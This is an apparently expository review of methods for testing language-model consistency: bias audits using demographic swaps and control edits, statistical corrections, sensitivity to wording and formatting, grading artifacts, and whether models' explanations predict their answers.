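Some researchers now report both how much a model's responses differ and the direction of those differences. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how models treat requests that would shift power, gives each model one measure that keeps the direction of the differences and another that ignores it. Young and Matthews report the flip rate in their triage audit separately from the ratio of flips that harm women to flips that harm men. *Fragile Reasoning*, by contrast, counts a flip only when the model solves the original problem and fails the edited one. An erratic model will produce many such flips, but it will also fail some originals and solve their edited versions. Without counting these reverse flips, we can't tell whether the edit made the problems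 harder.

### When a tiny shift looks large

For numerical scores, the tester subtracts one score from the other in each pair, after converting back any score from a reversed scale. A common summary is the paired effect size, which divides the average difference $\bar{\Delta}$ by the standard deviation of the differences $s_\Delta$, a measure of how much they vary from pair to pair:

$$d_z = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta}$$

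The effect size, which is the average shift divided by its standard deviation, measures how regular a shift is, and this is easily mistaken for how big it is. Suppose one judge takes an average of 0.1 points off essays with a girl's name, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another takes off an average of 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 1. The effect sizes are 2 and 0.5, so the first bias looks four times as large, although it lowers girls' scores by a fifth as much on average.

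In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents. They gave each model the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees and had it answer a 68-item questionnaire about work as each employee. They then changed the employee's gender, job role or education and ran the questionnaire again. Changing gender gave an average absolute effect size of 0.17, but the answers moved by only 0.06 human standard deviations, a unit based on how much real people's answers vary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest effect size for gender, at 0.40, but its answers moved by only 0.10 human standard deviations. The shifts varied little from person to person, so even a small average shift gave a comparatively large effect size.

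Repeat runs alone produced an effect size of about 0.09. This baseline is above zero because the researchers averaged absolute effect sizes, so random positive and negative shifts could not cancel. For $n$ respondents and purely random shifts, the expected size is roughly $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which is 0.08 for 100 people and 0.16 for 25. An effect of 0.17 in a survey of 25 would therefore be about what chance alone produces. On gender, 7 of the 37 models had effects below the baseline.

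The real employees' answers showed no significant gender difference, so even a small regular shift by gender in the models' answers has no support in the data. Changing the role between manager and non-manager, however, moved the models' answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. A model that imitates survey respondents should answer these two prompts differently. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend reporting shifts in human standard deviations, but scale points also work because the repeat-run baseline can use the same unit. For example, average answers differed by 0.26 points between the Lithuanian and English questionnaires, compared with 0.05 points between repeats.

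### Control edits

Repeat runs show whether an edit changed the output, but not which property of the edit caused the change. Replacing "he" with "she" changes both the patient's sex and the wording, and any change in wording may affect a model's output. To separate the two effects, a tester makes a control edit, which changes a similar amount of text but leaves the patient's sex the same.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%, a difference well within chance. On one triage question, paraphrases flipped the answer 6% of the time when they changed 5% of the tokens and 14% of the time when they changed 60%, so the researchers matched each paraphrase to the size of the edit it was meant to control for.

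They then reran an earlier study of how edits to patients' messages affect triage advice. Of 120 tests against matched paraphrases, 5 found a significant effect, all for a more emotional writing style on the smaller of two models and none for gender. Comparing the edits only with repeat runs would have suggested more effects. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the advice more than repeat runs did, but in 12 of those 14 it changed the advice no more than a paraphrase did. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the gap.

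Some biases still show up when compared with control edits. When Yang and colleagues had models classify biographies as describing a professor or a nurse, changing the subject from a man to a woman consistently lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40%. The model usually assigned such a high probability to its answer that this rarely changed the decision. The gender edit flipped the answer less than one percentage point more often than the paraphrase control did, so a test that counted only flips could easily have missed the bias. The control can also be too strict. If a paraphrase accidentally changes the meaning, the answer may change for that reason, which inflates the baseline that a real gender effect has to exceed.

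Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, compared several kinds of control. The study used ColBERTv2, a model that scores how well a document matches a search query rather than generating text. Here the documents were professional profiles, and the queries were questions such as "Who is an experienced doctor?". The score is a sum with one part for each query token, so Kong could see which tokens a change came from. In 55,440 name swaps, the parts for function words such as "who" and "is" changed 1.44 times as much as those for content words such as "experienced". This pattern could be a sign of name bias, so Kong tested whether other edits also produce it, in a smaller experiment with five swaps of each kind.

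| Edit | Example | Average change in score | Function words relative to content words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Emily to Lakisha | 11.4% | 1.39 |
| Invented word | Emily to Zephyrox | 13.7% | 1.59 |
| Number | ten to another number | 1.5% | 1.61 |
| Adjective | dedicated to committed | 3.4% | 1.17 |
| Institution | Harvard to Stanford | 4.7% | 0.92 |

The supposed fingerprint also appears when a number changes, so it isn't specific to names. The size of the change is harder to interpret. Names moved the score more than three times as much as the adjectives did, but invented words moved it even more, which suggests that unfamiliar spelling could be responsible. Invented words aren't a neutral control either, because replacing Emily with Zephyrox also removes a recognisable name. In a further analysis, race and gender labels helped to predict how the model would react to a new name, but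 so did the name's spelling. Spelling and social group are correlated in real names, and Kong concludes that the results neither establish nor rule out a bias specific to identity.

Controls work best when they use the same cases as the swap. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) used 300 separate control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, and the decision flipped in about 5% of them. Swapping names and other demographic details flipped only 2.2% of decisions on average across eleven models. A comma is unlikely to matter more than a name, so the control cases may have been more borderline.

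### Many tests and few pairs

A tester who uses a 5% threshold for 20 comparisons has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the comparisons are independent and no real effects exist. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Young and Matthews compared models in 20 tests, so they required a probability below 0.0025. The hiring example, at 0.006, would meet the 5% threshold as a single test but not the corrected threshold for 20 tests.

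Other corrections are less strict. Suppose five tests give the probabilities in the first column.

| Result | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.021 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 0.039 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 0.300 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni accepts one result. Holm's method, which Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė use, accepts results down the list until one exceeds its limit, which gives two. Both methods keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method finds the last result within its limit and accepts it and everything above it, four in all. It is designed only to keep the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results below 5%. Basu and Chakraborty used it for 330 tests, where Bonferroni would have required a probability below 0.00015.

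A stricter threshold makes real effects easier to miss, and so does a small sample. Even if four flips all go the same way, the exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.125. The pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues had four patients, so it could not have detected a bias in any single decision. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six flips. A tester needs 289 cases to expect 25 flips from chance alone at the 8.7% baseline that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured. For individual decisions, the number of cases needed ranges from 140 to 1,125.

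Basu and Chakraborty state that 50 cases give an 80% chance of detecting a flip rate of 10% against their 5% baseline. The 80% seems too high, because the exact test they name requires at least six flips in 50 cases, and a true rate of 10% produces that many only 38% of the time.

Repeating the same few cases doesn't rule out chance. Kong's experiment had 280 tests with names and 280 with invented words, but each set reused the same five swaps. The ratio of function-word to content-word changes would be significantly higher for invented words than for names if every test counted as independent, but the difference was not significant when Kong treated the five swaps as the sample.

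The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that a model treats both versions alike. In the example with 21 flips each way, the estimated gap between men and women is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points in favour of men to about 6 in favour of women. An employer could not rule out a bias of 5 points on that evidence. To support a claim of equal treatment, the tester should decide in advance how large a gap would be acceptable and collect enough pairs to rule out anything larger. At the same rate of flips, narrowing the interval to 2 points either side takes about 2,000 pairs.

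## How much does wording alone change answers, and why?

Rewording a set of questions barely changes how many of them a model gets right, but it often changes which ones. Faghih and colleagues measured both effects on 13 models, from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-4.1. They sampled questions from SimpleQA (short facts), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics).

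GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. Each request for a paraphrase suggested either a change, such as reordering the clauses or using safe synonyms, or a tone, such as casual, polite or inquisitive. After filtering, each GSM8K problem had about eight paraphrases on average. Every model tested answered each wording once, always choosing the highest-scoring token. A program checked the mathematics answers, and four language models graded the factual ones as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A grade counted only if at least three of the four models gave it.

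### Steady averages, unsteady answers

Suppose a model answers five questions, each in its original wording and in five rewordings.

| Question | Original wording | Rewordings answered correctly | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 5 of 5 | right |
| B | right | 1 of 5 | wrong |
| C | wrong | 4 of 5 | right |
| D | wrong | 0 of 5 | wrong |
| E | right | 4 of 5 | right |

Accuracy is 60% both on the original wordings and by majority answer, because the loss on B and the gain on C cancel out. The original and majority answers disagree on 40% of the questions (the mismatch rate). The majority answer is wrong on one of the three questions the model got right at first, a flip rate of 33%. Three of the five sets (B, C and E) contain conflicting answers. The model is right on at least one wording for 80% of the questions, but on every wording for only 20%.

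In the real data, average accuracy across all the wordings was usually within five points of accuracy on the original, and the largest drop was 7.3 points. Individual answers varied much more. The smallest Qwen 3 model had both the highest mismatch rate, 23.3%, and the highest share of sets containing conflicting answers, 47.6%. The table gives results on TruthfulQA, in per cent.

| Model | Right, original wording | Right, majority answer | Mismatch rate | Right on any wording | Right on every wording |
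|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 75.1 | 9.1 | 85.7 | 58.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 65.2 | 62.4 | 13.7 | 75.5 | 44.1 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 56.3 | 16.4 | 72.2 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.8 | 28.8 | 17.2 | 51.0 | 13.1 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 16.9 | 16.9 | 23.1 | 37.4 | 7.0 |

Qwen 3 1.7B has the same accuracy in both columns, yet its mismatch rate is 23.1%. That figure overstates how often correctness changed, because a move from a wrong answer to "I don't know" also counts as a mismatch on the factual sets. The flip rates show that, after rewording, the model no longer correctly answered 33.8% of the questions it had got right, and correctly answered 6.9% of those it had not. Each of these flip rates amounts to 5.7% of all questions, so about 11% of the questions changed between right and not right, and the other 12% moved between wrong and not attempted. The mathematics sets have no "not attempted"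 grade, so every mismatch there is a change in correctness. The mismatch rate was 23.3% for Qwen 3 0.6B on MATH-500 (30 of 129 problems) and 4.9% for GPT-4.1.

Faulty paraphrases explain some of the remaining mismatches. When Faghih and colleagues kept only the GSM8K paraphrases that GPT-5 also approved, the share that human annotators accepted rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. The weakest models' rates hardly changed, and Qwen 3 0.6B's rose slightly, from 17.7% to 18.8%. A strong model makes few mistakes on school mathematics, so a few bad paraphrases can account for much of its apparent inconsistency.

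The "any wording" and "every wording" columns give upper and lower estimates of what a model can do. Faghih and colleagues take a correct answer on at least one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge, since it is unlikely to guess a fact by luck. That argument works for the name of a city but is weaker for a question with only a few plausible answers, because each extra wording gives the model another chance to guess correctly. The experiment also had no repeat-run baseline, so running the original wording again might have recovered some of the same answers through ordinary randomness. For the two mathematics sets, the published tables give different figures for how often models were right on every wording (70% or 87% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K), so the factual sets are the safer guide.

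Larger models were generally more consistent, and so were models that reasoned at length before answering. With reasoning on, Qwen 3 8B's mismatch rate fell from 15.7% to 8.0% on TruthfulQA and from 8.4% to 2.2% on MATH-500. Extra reasoning can correct a calculation, but it can't supply an obscure fact that the model doesn't know. On SimpleQA, which tests such facts, the 8B model's mismatch rate rose from 16.3% to 20.2%, and the 14B and 32B models also became less consistent.

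### Is the sensitivity a grading error?

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) describes several earlier studies that reported far larger effects. Sclar and co-workers found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompts that differed only in details such as spacing, capitals and separators. Cao and co-workers found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B, whose worst score was 9%.

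Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers grade answers. One common method uses a program that looks for a fixed form of the answer, such as "B", and marks the model wrong if it writes "the second option" instead. For multiple-choice questions, researchers often compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options and take the highest as its choice, without having it write an answer. An instruction that makes the model likely to start with a phrase such as "The correct answer is" can distort these probabilities even if the model would have gone on to name the right option.

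To test this, Hua and colleagues wrote 12 versions of the instructions around each question, varying the phrasing, the option labels and the requested answer format but leaving the question unchanged. They graded seven models on six question sets, using both the rigid methods and a judge that compared the meaning of each response with the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% under probability-based scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points under that method and about half a point with the judge.

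Model rankings also became steadier. A rank correlation of 1 means two instructions put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between instructions was 0.30 with rigid scoring and 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA, a harder science set, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the order of those four models still depended heavily on the instructions. On mathematics problems, where the rigid method used software that recognises equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 under both methods. The problem with rigid scoring is therefore crude matching, which a well-designed program can avoid as well as a judge can.

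Even with better grading, the correctness of some answers depended on the instruction. Human annotators graded the answers to 300 of the questions, 50 from each set, under all 12 instructions. Correctness changed under at least one instruction for 27% of the questions overall, with rates of 12% on SimpleQA and 48% on GPQA. Hua and colleagues describe this as minimal variation because the 12 grades for a question usually agreed. If each answer had an independent 2.6% chance of deviating, a user who asks once would seldom see a deviation, but a tester who requires all 12 answers to agree would reject about 27% of the questions.

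Faghih and colleagues' findings are therefore compatible with Hua and colleagues'. Both groups found that average accuracy is fairly steady when the grading is sound, but that the answers to some questions change. Rigid grading can't explain most of the changes that Faghih's group found, because their judges compared meanings and their program accepted equivalent numbers. Instructions may matter more than the wording of the question. When Hua's group varied the instructions, GPT-4.1-mini gave conflicting answers to 32% of the mathematics problems in their human-graded sample, compared with 7.5% when Faghih's group reworded the problems themselves. However, the two groups used different problems, and the 32% figure comes from only 50.

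Some large effects of formatting are still hard to classify. Testers often put a few worked examples before the real question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separated these examples, trying 30 separators on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Scores with the best and worst separators differed by 18 to 29 points for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?".

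GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over all 30 separators, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance around that average. A capable model that drops to 33% because of one character may have stopped giving answers in the expected form or misread where the examples end. Grading the same responses by meaning would show which. Larger size did not make the models less sensitive to the separator in this experiment. On a test of common sense, the gap between separators was 29 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 40 points for the 70B version.

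### How a small edit reaches the answer

A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which successive layers transform. The model uses the list at the last position, called a hidden state, to compute the probability of the next token. Two prompts with the same meaning but different wording start from different tokens, so they produce different hidden states. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) analyse how far that difference can change the output.

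They treat the model as a mathematical function whose input is a hidden state $h$ and whose output is the log probability of some next token $y$, such as the letter of the correct option. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a curved function by a straight line around one point. For two prompts with hidden states $h_0$ and $h_1$, it gives

$$\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla \log p(y \mid h_0) \cdot (h_1 - h_0)$$

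The gradient, written $\nabla$, consists of the rates at which the log probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. A standard inequality (Cauchy-Schwarz) then limits the size of the difference:

$$|\Delta \log p| \lesssim \lVert \nabla \log p(y \mid h_0) \rVert \times \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert$$

The output can change by at most the steepness of the function multiplied by the distance between the hidden states, so two nearby hidden states can produce very different outputs only if the function is steep. For example, if the steepness is 0.05 and the distance is 10, the log probability can change by up to 0.5. This multiplies the probability by at most $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, so an answer's probability could rise from 40% to 66%.

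Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters, using 12 instruction templates with the same meaning. In Llama 3.2 3B, the steepness fell from layer to layer, but the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 to about 70, so the limit on the change in output rose. In an image classifier that they examined for comparison, pictures of the same class moved closer together over most of its layers. They conclude that language models don't cluster equivalent inputs in this way and can therefore respond differently to prompts with the same meaning.

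The mathematics supports only part of this conclusion. A high limit allows a large change in output but doesn't require one, and the straight-line approximation is reliable only when the hidden states are close together. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven. Liu and Chu rescaled the classifier's lists to a length of 1 before measuring distances, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 shows that they did not rescale the language model's lists the same way. Hidden states tend to get longer in later layers, which alone would increase the distance between them.

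Liu and Chu provide more direct evidence from an intervention. They ran a model on one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from an equivalent prompt, and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average gap in log probability between the prompts was 2.49, which corresponds to a twelvefold difference in probability. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way through the model reduced the gap to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73. The difference in hidden states carries the effect of the wording, though this is partly true by construction, since the remaining layers work from the other prompt's hidden state.

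Typing errors generally changed the hidden state most, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation marks. Replacing one to three words with synonyms changed it least. A misspelling can split a familiar word into several unusual tokens, while a synonym leaves most tokens unchanged. This helps explain why how small an edit looks to a reader is a poor guide to how much it affects a model.

In all but two of the 11 models, the template also explained more of the variation in the answer token's score than the question did. Differences in how the 12 templates end may help explain this. Several end with "Answer:", which makes a letter the natural next token. Others stop after the last option, where a model might first write a sentence. The probability of an immediate "B" would then change a great deal even if the model's eventual choice did not. Hua and colleagues describe this weakness in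 probability-based scoring.

Much of the effect of wording depends on the particular question, so a user can't simply find the best wording and keep it. Sadrieh compared two gaps on 11 question sets. The first is the gap between the best and worst template for each question, averaged over the questions. The second is the gap in average score between the best and worst template for the whole set. If one template works only for question A and another only for question B, the first gap is as large as it can be, but the second is zero because the two templates have the same average. Across four models that Sadrieh had trained in various ways, the second gap was 54% smaller than the first, and on four of the question sets it was more than 70% smaller. This dependence on the question is why a change in wording can alter so many answers while leaving the average score the same.

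### Recall of familiar text

Popular riddles, sayings and test questions appear many times in training data, often with their answers. A prompt that resembles one of them can lead a model to give the familiar answer even when a changed detail makes that answer wrong. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 pairs of questions. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the name of the horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is three days after Friday.

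Fascendini and colleagues tested pairs of nearly identical prompts that should get different answers, so a model fails if it gives the same answer to both. Paraphrase tests assume the opposite, that the answers should match. They asked nine models every question ten times and gave each of 100 people six of the questions.

| | Genuine riddles | Lookalikes needing a plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
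| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the lookalikes, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In 90.8% of their errors on the lookalikes, they gave an inventive explanation where a plain one was enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and answered 91% of all the questions correctly, so a model can largely avoid the problem.

To see whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and those that could recite more riddles also solved more of them. The better a model had memorised a particular riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to answer the lookalike correctly. General skill at riddles would not improve performance on a riddle while worsening it on the lookalike, so this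 is the study's best evidence that recalling a riddle interferes with reading its lookalike.

The size of the effect is less certain. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, which might have helped them notice the changed detail. Thirty pairs is a small sample, and some of the lookalikes are odd questions. One describes a girl holding an open book and reading it, then asks how she is using it. Wording such as "How is this possible?" also implies that something needs explaining, so looking for a trick isn't unreasonable. But people saw the same wording and mostly gave the plain answer.

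Memorisation of published test questions can't account for all sensitivity to wording. If it did, rewording would nearly always make answers worse. In the GSM8K results of Faghih and colleagues, GPT-3.5's majority answer after rewording was wrong on about 52 problems it had solved in the original wording, but right on about 66 it had failed.

Altered sayings, like those in the wisdom pairs of Sonoda and Srinivasan, raise the same question. For example, "a bird in hand is worth three in a bush" changes the number of birds in the bush from the familiar two to three. Both versions advise people to keep what they have instead of risking it for something bigger, but the altered one is slightly more cautious because each uncertain bird is worth a third of a certain one instead of half.

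A model could explain the altered saying correctly by working through the comparison, or by ignoring the new number and repeating the usual explanation, which still fits. Matching explanations of the two versions would therefore be weak evidence that the model had taken the change into account. If the unfamiliar number prevented recall, the model might instead explain the altered saying literally, as advice about catching birds, and comparing the two explanations would then reveal the failure.

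Adding a version that reverses the advice, such as "a bird in hand is worth less than one in the bush", would show whether a model is recalling the proverb or using the wording it was given. A model has taken account of the wording if it gives the usual advice for two birds and for three, but the opposite advice for the reversed version. If it still explains the reversed version as advice to keep what one has, it is recalling the familiar proverb.

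### Paraphrasing the question before answering

If some wordings lead to better answers, a model might benefit from rewording the question. Faghih and colleagues tested this on part of SimpleQA by instructing each model to write several paraphrases, use them to understand the question, and then give one final answer. The share of correct answers rose for six of seven models, but most of the models also gave more wrong answers.

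| Model | Correct, before and after | Incorrect, before and after | Correct among attempted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% to 41.8% | 50.0% to 50.2% | 44% to 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% to 18.4% | 25.5% to 18.9% | 45% to 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% to 12.3% | 39.5% to 68.2% | 19% to 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% to 5.8% | 39.2% to 54.0% | 9% to 10% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% to 4.0% | 48.3% to 76.3% | 5% to 5% |
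| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% to 2.0% | 3.7% to 10.8% | 21% to 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5% to 1.1% | 2.4% to 21.8% | 17% to 5% |

Per hundred questions, GPT-3.5 gave 3 more correct answers and 29 more wrong ones, because it declined to answer much less often. The technique made most models more willing to answer, with little sign that it made them more reliable. GPT-4o instead answered less often and gave fewer correct answers, but it was right more often when it did answer. The experiment measured only accuracy. Testing whether the technique makes a model more consistent would require applying it to several wordings of each question and comparing the final answers.

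A different approach is to answer each paraphrase separately and take the majority answer, which should depend less on any single wording. But it doesn't make the answers more accurate. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1's majority answers scored within about a point of its original answers on three of the four question sets, and 3.5 points lower on MATH-500. Answering eight paraphrases also takes about eight times as much compute as answering once.

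Sometimes a clearer prompt is enough to improve accuracy. When Su and colleagues told Qwen2.5 7B which character separated the worked examples, its MMLU accuracy rose by 14.2 points. This works only when the tester already knows which detail of the prompt is lowering accuracy.

### Training a model to ignore the form of a prompt

Developers can also train a model on several wordings of each example. Training software computes a gradient, which shows how changing each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) would improve the answer. When a batch contains many wordings of one example, the usual method averages their gradients. Sadrieh found that these gradients often conflict. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings had gradients that would move a parameter in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total strength of the updates.

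One of Sadrieh's two remedies, Prompt-TIES, resolves these conflicts in three steps. It first discards the smallest 20% of the gradient values for each wording. Then, for each parameter, it chooses the sign with the larger total magnitude and averages only the values with that sign. If three wordings give a parameter the values +0.6, +0.4 and −0.1, the ordinary average is +0.3. Assuming all three survive the first step, Prompt-TIES drops the negative value and uses +0.5. The other remedy, Prompt-DARE, discards values at random in the first step and enlarges the rest to compensate.

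Sadrieh trained four models on 48 data sets and tested them on 11 others, with 5 to 15 human-written templates for each. The main measure of consistency was the variance of a question's scores across templates, excluding questions the model never answered well. If answers are scored 0 or 1, a question the model gets right under half of the templates has a variance of 0.25. Both remedies roughly halved the average variance in the two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 3 0.6B, to about 0.06. The Llama model became somewhat less accurate, while the Qwen model became more accurate.

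The remedies had no such advantage in the two models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, and suggests that such updates can't be combined parameter by parameter. The larger models were already steadier, with a variance below 0.03 under the best training methods. Because the small and large models also differed in training method, the experiment can't show whether size or training method prevented the gain.

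A simpler method, mixing all the wordings into the training data in random order, gave the highest average accuracy in three of the four models, between 1.4 and 2.6 points above training on a single wording. However, it did not reliably reduce the variance. The best method might therefore depend on whether a developer wants more correct answers or the same answer to every wording.

A model that answers more consistently can still be wrong. Sadrieh examined six questions that the ordinary version of Llama 3.2 1B had answered especially erratically. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every template for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

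There is some doubt about how much the substance of the answers improved, because Sadrieh's main score, Rouge-L, measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. A correct reply in different words therefore loses marks. When Sadrieh instead checked which of the listed options each model gave the highest probability, the gap between the best and worst templates shrank for all four models. Hua and colleagues found that probability-based scoring exaggerated the effect of wording, while here it reduced it. The two experiments used different templates and differently trained models, so neither scoring method has a fixed bias that a tester could subtract. Grading Sadrieh's outputs by meaning would show how much of the reduced variance comes from agreement on the answer rather than on its form.

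## Do a model's explanations stay the same?

Two explanations can share nearly all their words and give opposite reasons, or share none and give the same reason. Suppose a triage model explains one patient's ranking in three separate runs:

- A: "The patient is urgent because her blood pressure is low."
- B: "The patient is urgent because her blood pressure is high."
- C: "Hypotension makes this case a priority."

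Hypotension means low blood pressure, so A and C agree and B contradicts both. Some common comparison methods get this wrong.

### Four ways to compare explanations

The simplest method, Jaccard similarity, ignores common words such as "the" and "because", then divides the number of words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. A and B share four of six words ("patient", "urgent", "blood" and "pressure"), which gives 0.67. A and C share none, which gives 0, so the contradictory pair scores higher than the pair that agrees.

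A second method, which Rauba and colleagues used, compares embeddings, or lists of numbers that represent meaning. The usual measure for two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

If the embeddings of A and B were (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2), the similarity would be 13/14, or 0.93, though real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers. Embeddings can capture the link between "hypotension" and "low blood pressure", but they are worse at separating A from B because "low" and "high" occur in similar contexts and so tend to have similar embeddings.

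An entailment classifier suits this example better. If it handles the medical term correctly, it should classify A and C as entailing each other and A as contradicting B. One-way entailment can also reveal an added reason. For example, "her blood pressure is low and she is confused" entails "her blood pressure is low", but not the other way round. An average of entailment probabilities, like the text-consistency measure in the proverb test, doesn't distinguish an added reason from a contradiction.

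A person can also code the reasons by hand, listing each one and assigning it to a category. A matches C but not B if low and high blood pressure are separate categories, but all three match if blood pressure is a single category. The tester should therefore fix the categories before reading the explanations, and have two people code the reasons independently.

Coding the reasons into categories helps to separate harmless variation from a change of reasons. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asks models for exactly three ranked reasons and measures "positional instability", the share of the three positions whose text changes when the same input is repeated. Suppose a model explains a loan decision by income, age and occupation the first time, and by earnings, age and occupation the second. The instability is one third, although only a word has changed. Giving the model a fixed list of names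 for the reasons removes this problem, but swapping income and age would still change two of the three positions, even though the reasons are the same.

Even a different reason doesn't always mean the model decided differently. A patient may have both low blood pressure and chest pain, and a model that gives only one reason could reasonably give either. The tester can count how often each reason appears over many runs of both prompts. If blood pressure appears in 60% of the explanations for men and 58% of those for women, a difference between any two explanations is probably random variation. If the figures are 60% and 20%, the stated reasons have changed with the patient's sex. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) likewise argues that tests of faithfulness should not treat a single run as conclusive.

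### Predicting the answer to a related question

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed judging an explanation by how well it lets a reader predict the model's answers to related questions, which they call counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly". A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, it is right about penguins, but its explanation has misled the reader about how it answers such questions. A factually correct explanation can also mislead. GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then said that pork belly would not be hard to find there.

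We can also tell different wording from different reasons by comparing what the explanations lead us to expect in other cases. If a model says eagles can fly because "all birds can fly" or because "eagles are birds, and every bird flies," we would expect it to say penguins can fly too. "Eagles have large, strong wings" doesn't lead to that expectation, so it gives a different reason for the same answer.

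To measure simulatability, the tester collects related questions and keeps the set $C^*$ for which the explanation lets a reader infer an answer. Precision is the share of these inferences that match the model's actual answers:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o(x')]$$

Here $h(x')$ is the answer the reader expects to question $x'$, and $o(x')$ is the answer the model gives. Generality measures how varied the questions are. It is 1 minus their average similarity $\alpha$, taken over all pairs:

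$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average of } \alpha(x', x'')$$

Suppose the explanation is "all birds can fly" and the tester asks whether penguins, sparrows, ostriches and bats can fly. The question about bats doesn't count because the explanation covers only birds. The reader expects "yes" to the other three. If the model's answer is "yes" only for sparrows, precision is 1/3. Any two of the remaining questions contain three different content words between them and share one ("fly"), so their Jaccard similarity is 1/3 and generality is 2/3.

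In the 2023 experiment, people predicted how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions that required combining several facts. Precision was between 77% and 84%. As a check, the researchers forced the models to justify an answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure detects bad explanations. How plausible people found an explanation was almost uncorrelated with its precision (about 0.02). Training a model on people's approval could therefore make its explanations more convincing without making its behaviour easier to predict.

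A precision of 80% is hard to interpret on its own, because the reader also saw the model's original answer and could have guessed many of the other answers without the explanation. Later researchers therefore compared predictions made with and without the explanation.

### Prediction with and without the explanation

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) tested whether a model's explanations help people and model judges predict its answers to related questions. Hong and Roth made the related questions in seven ways. In three of them, a language model wrote the questions, and the others used set kinds of edit, such as changing "all" to "some" or replacing a key term with a synonym. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker of two model judges and 15 points for the stronger one. Without an explanation, the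 weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time on one kind of question. That is worse than a coin toss, probably because a judge could decide that it had too little information to predict an answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from judges guessing more often when they had an explanation.

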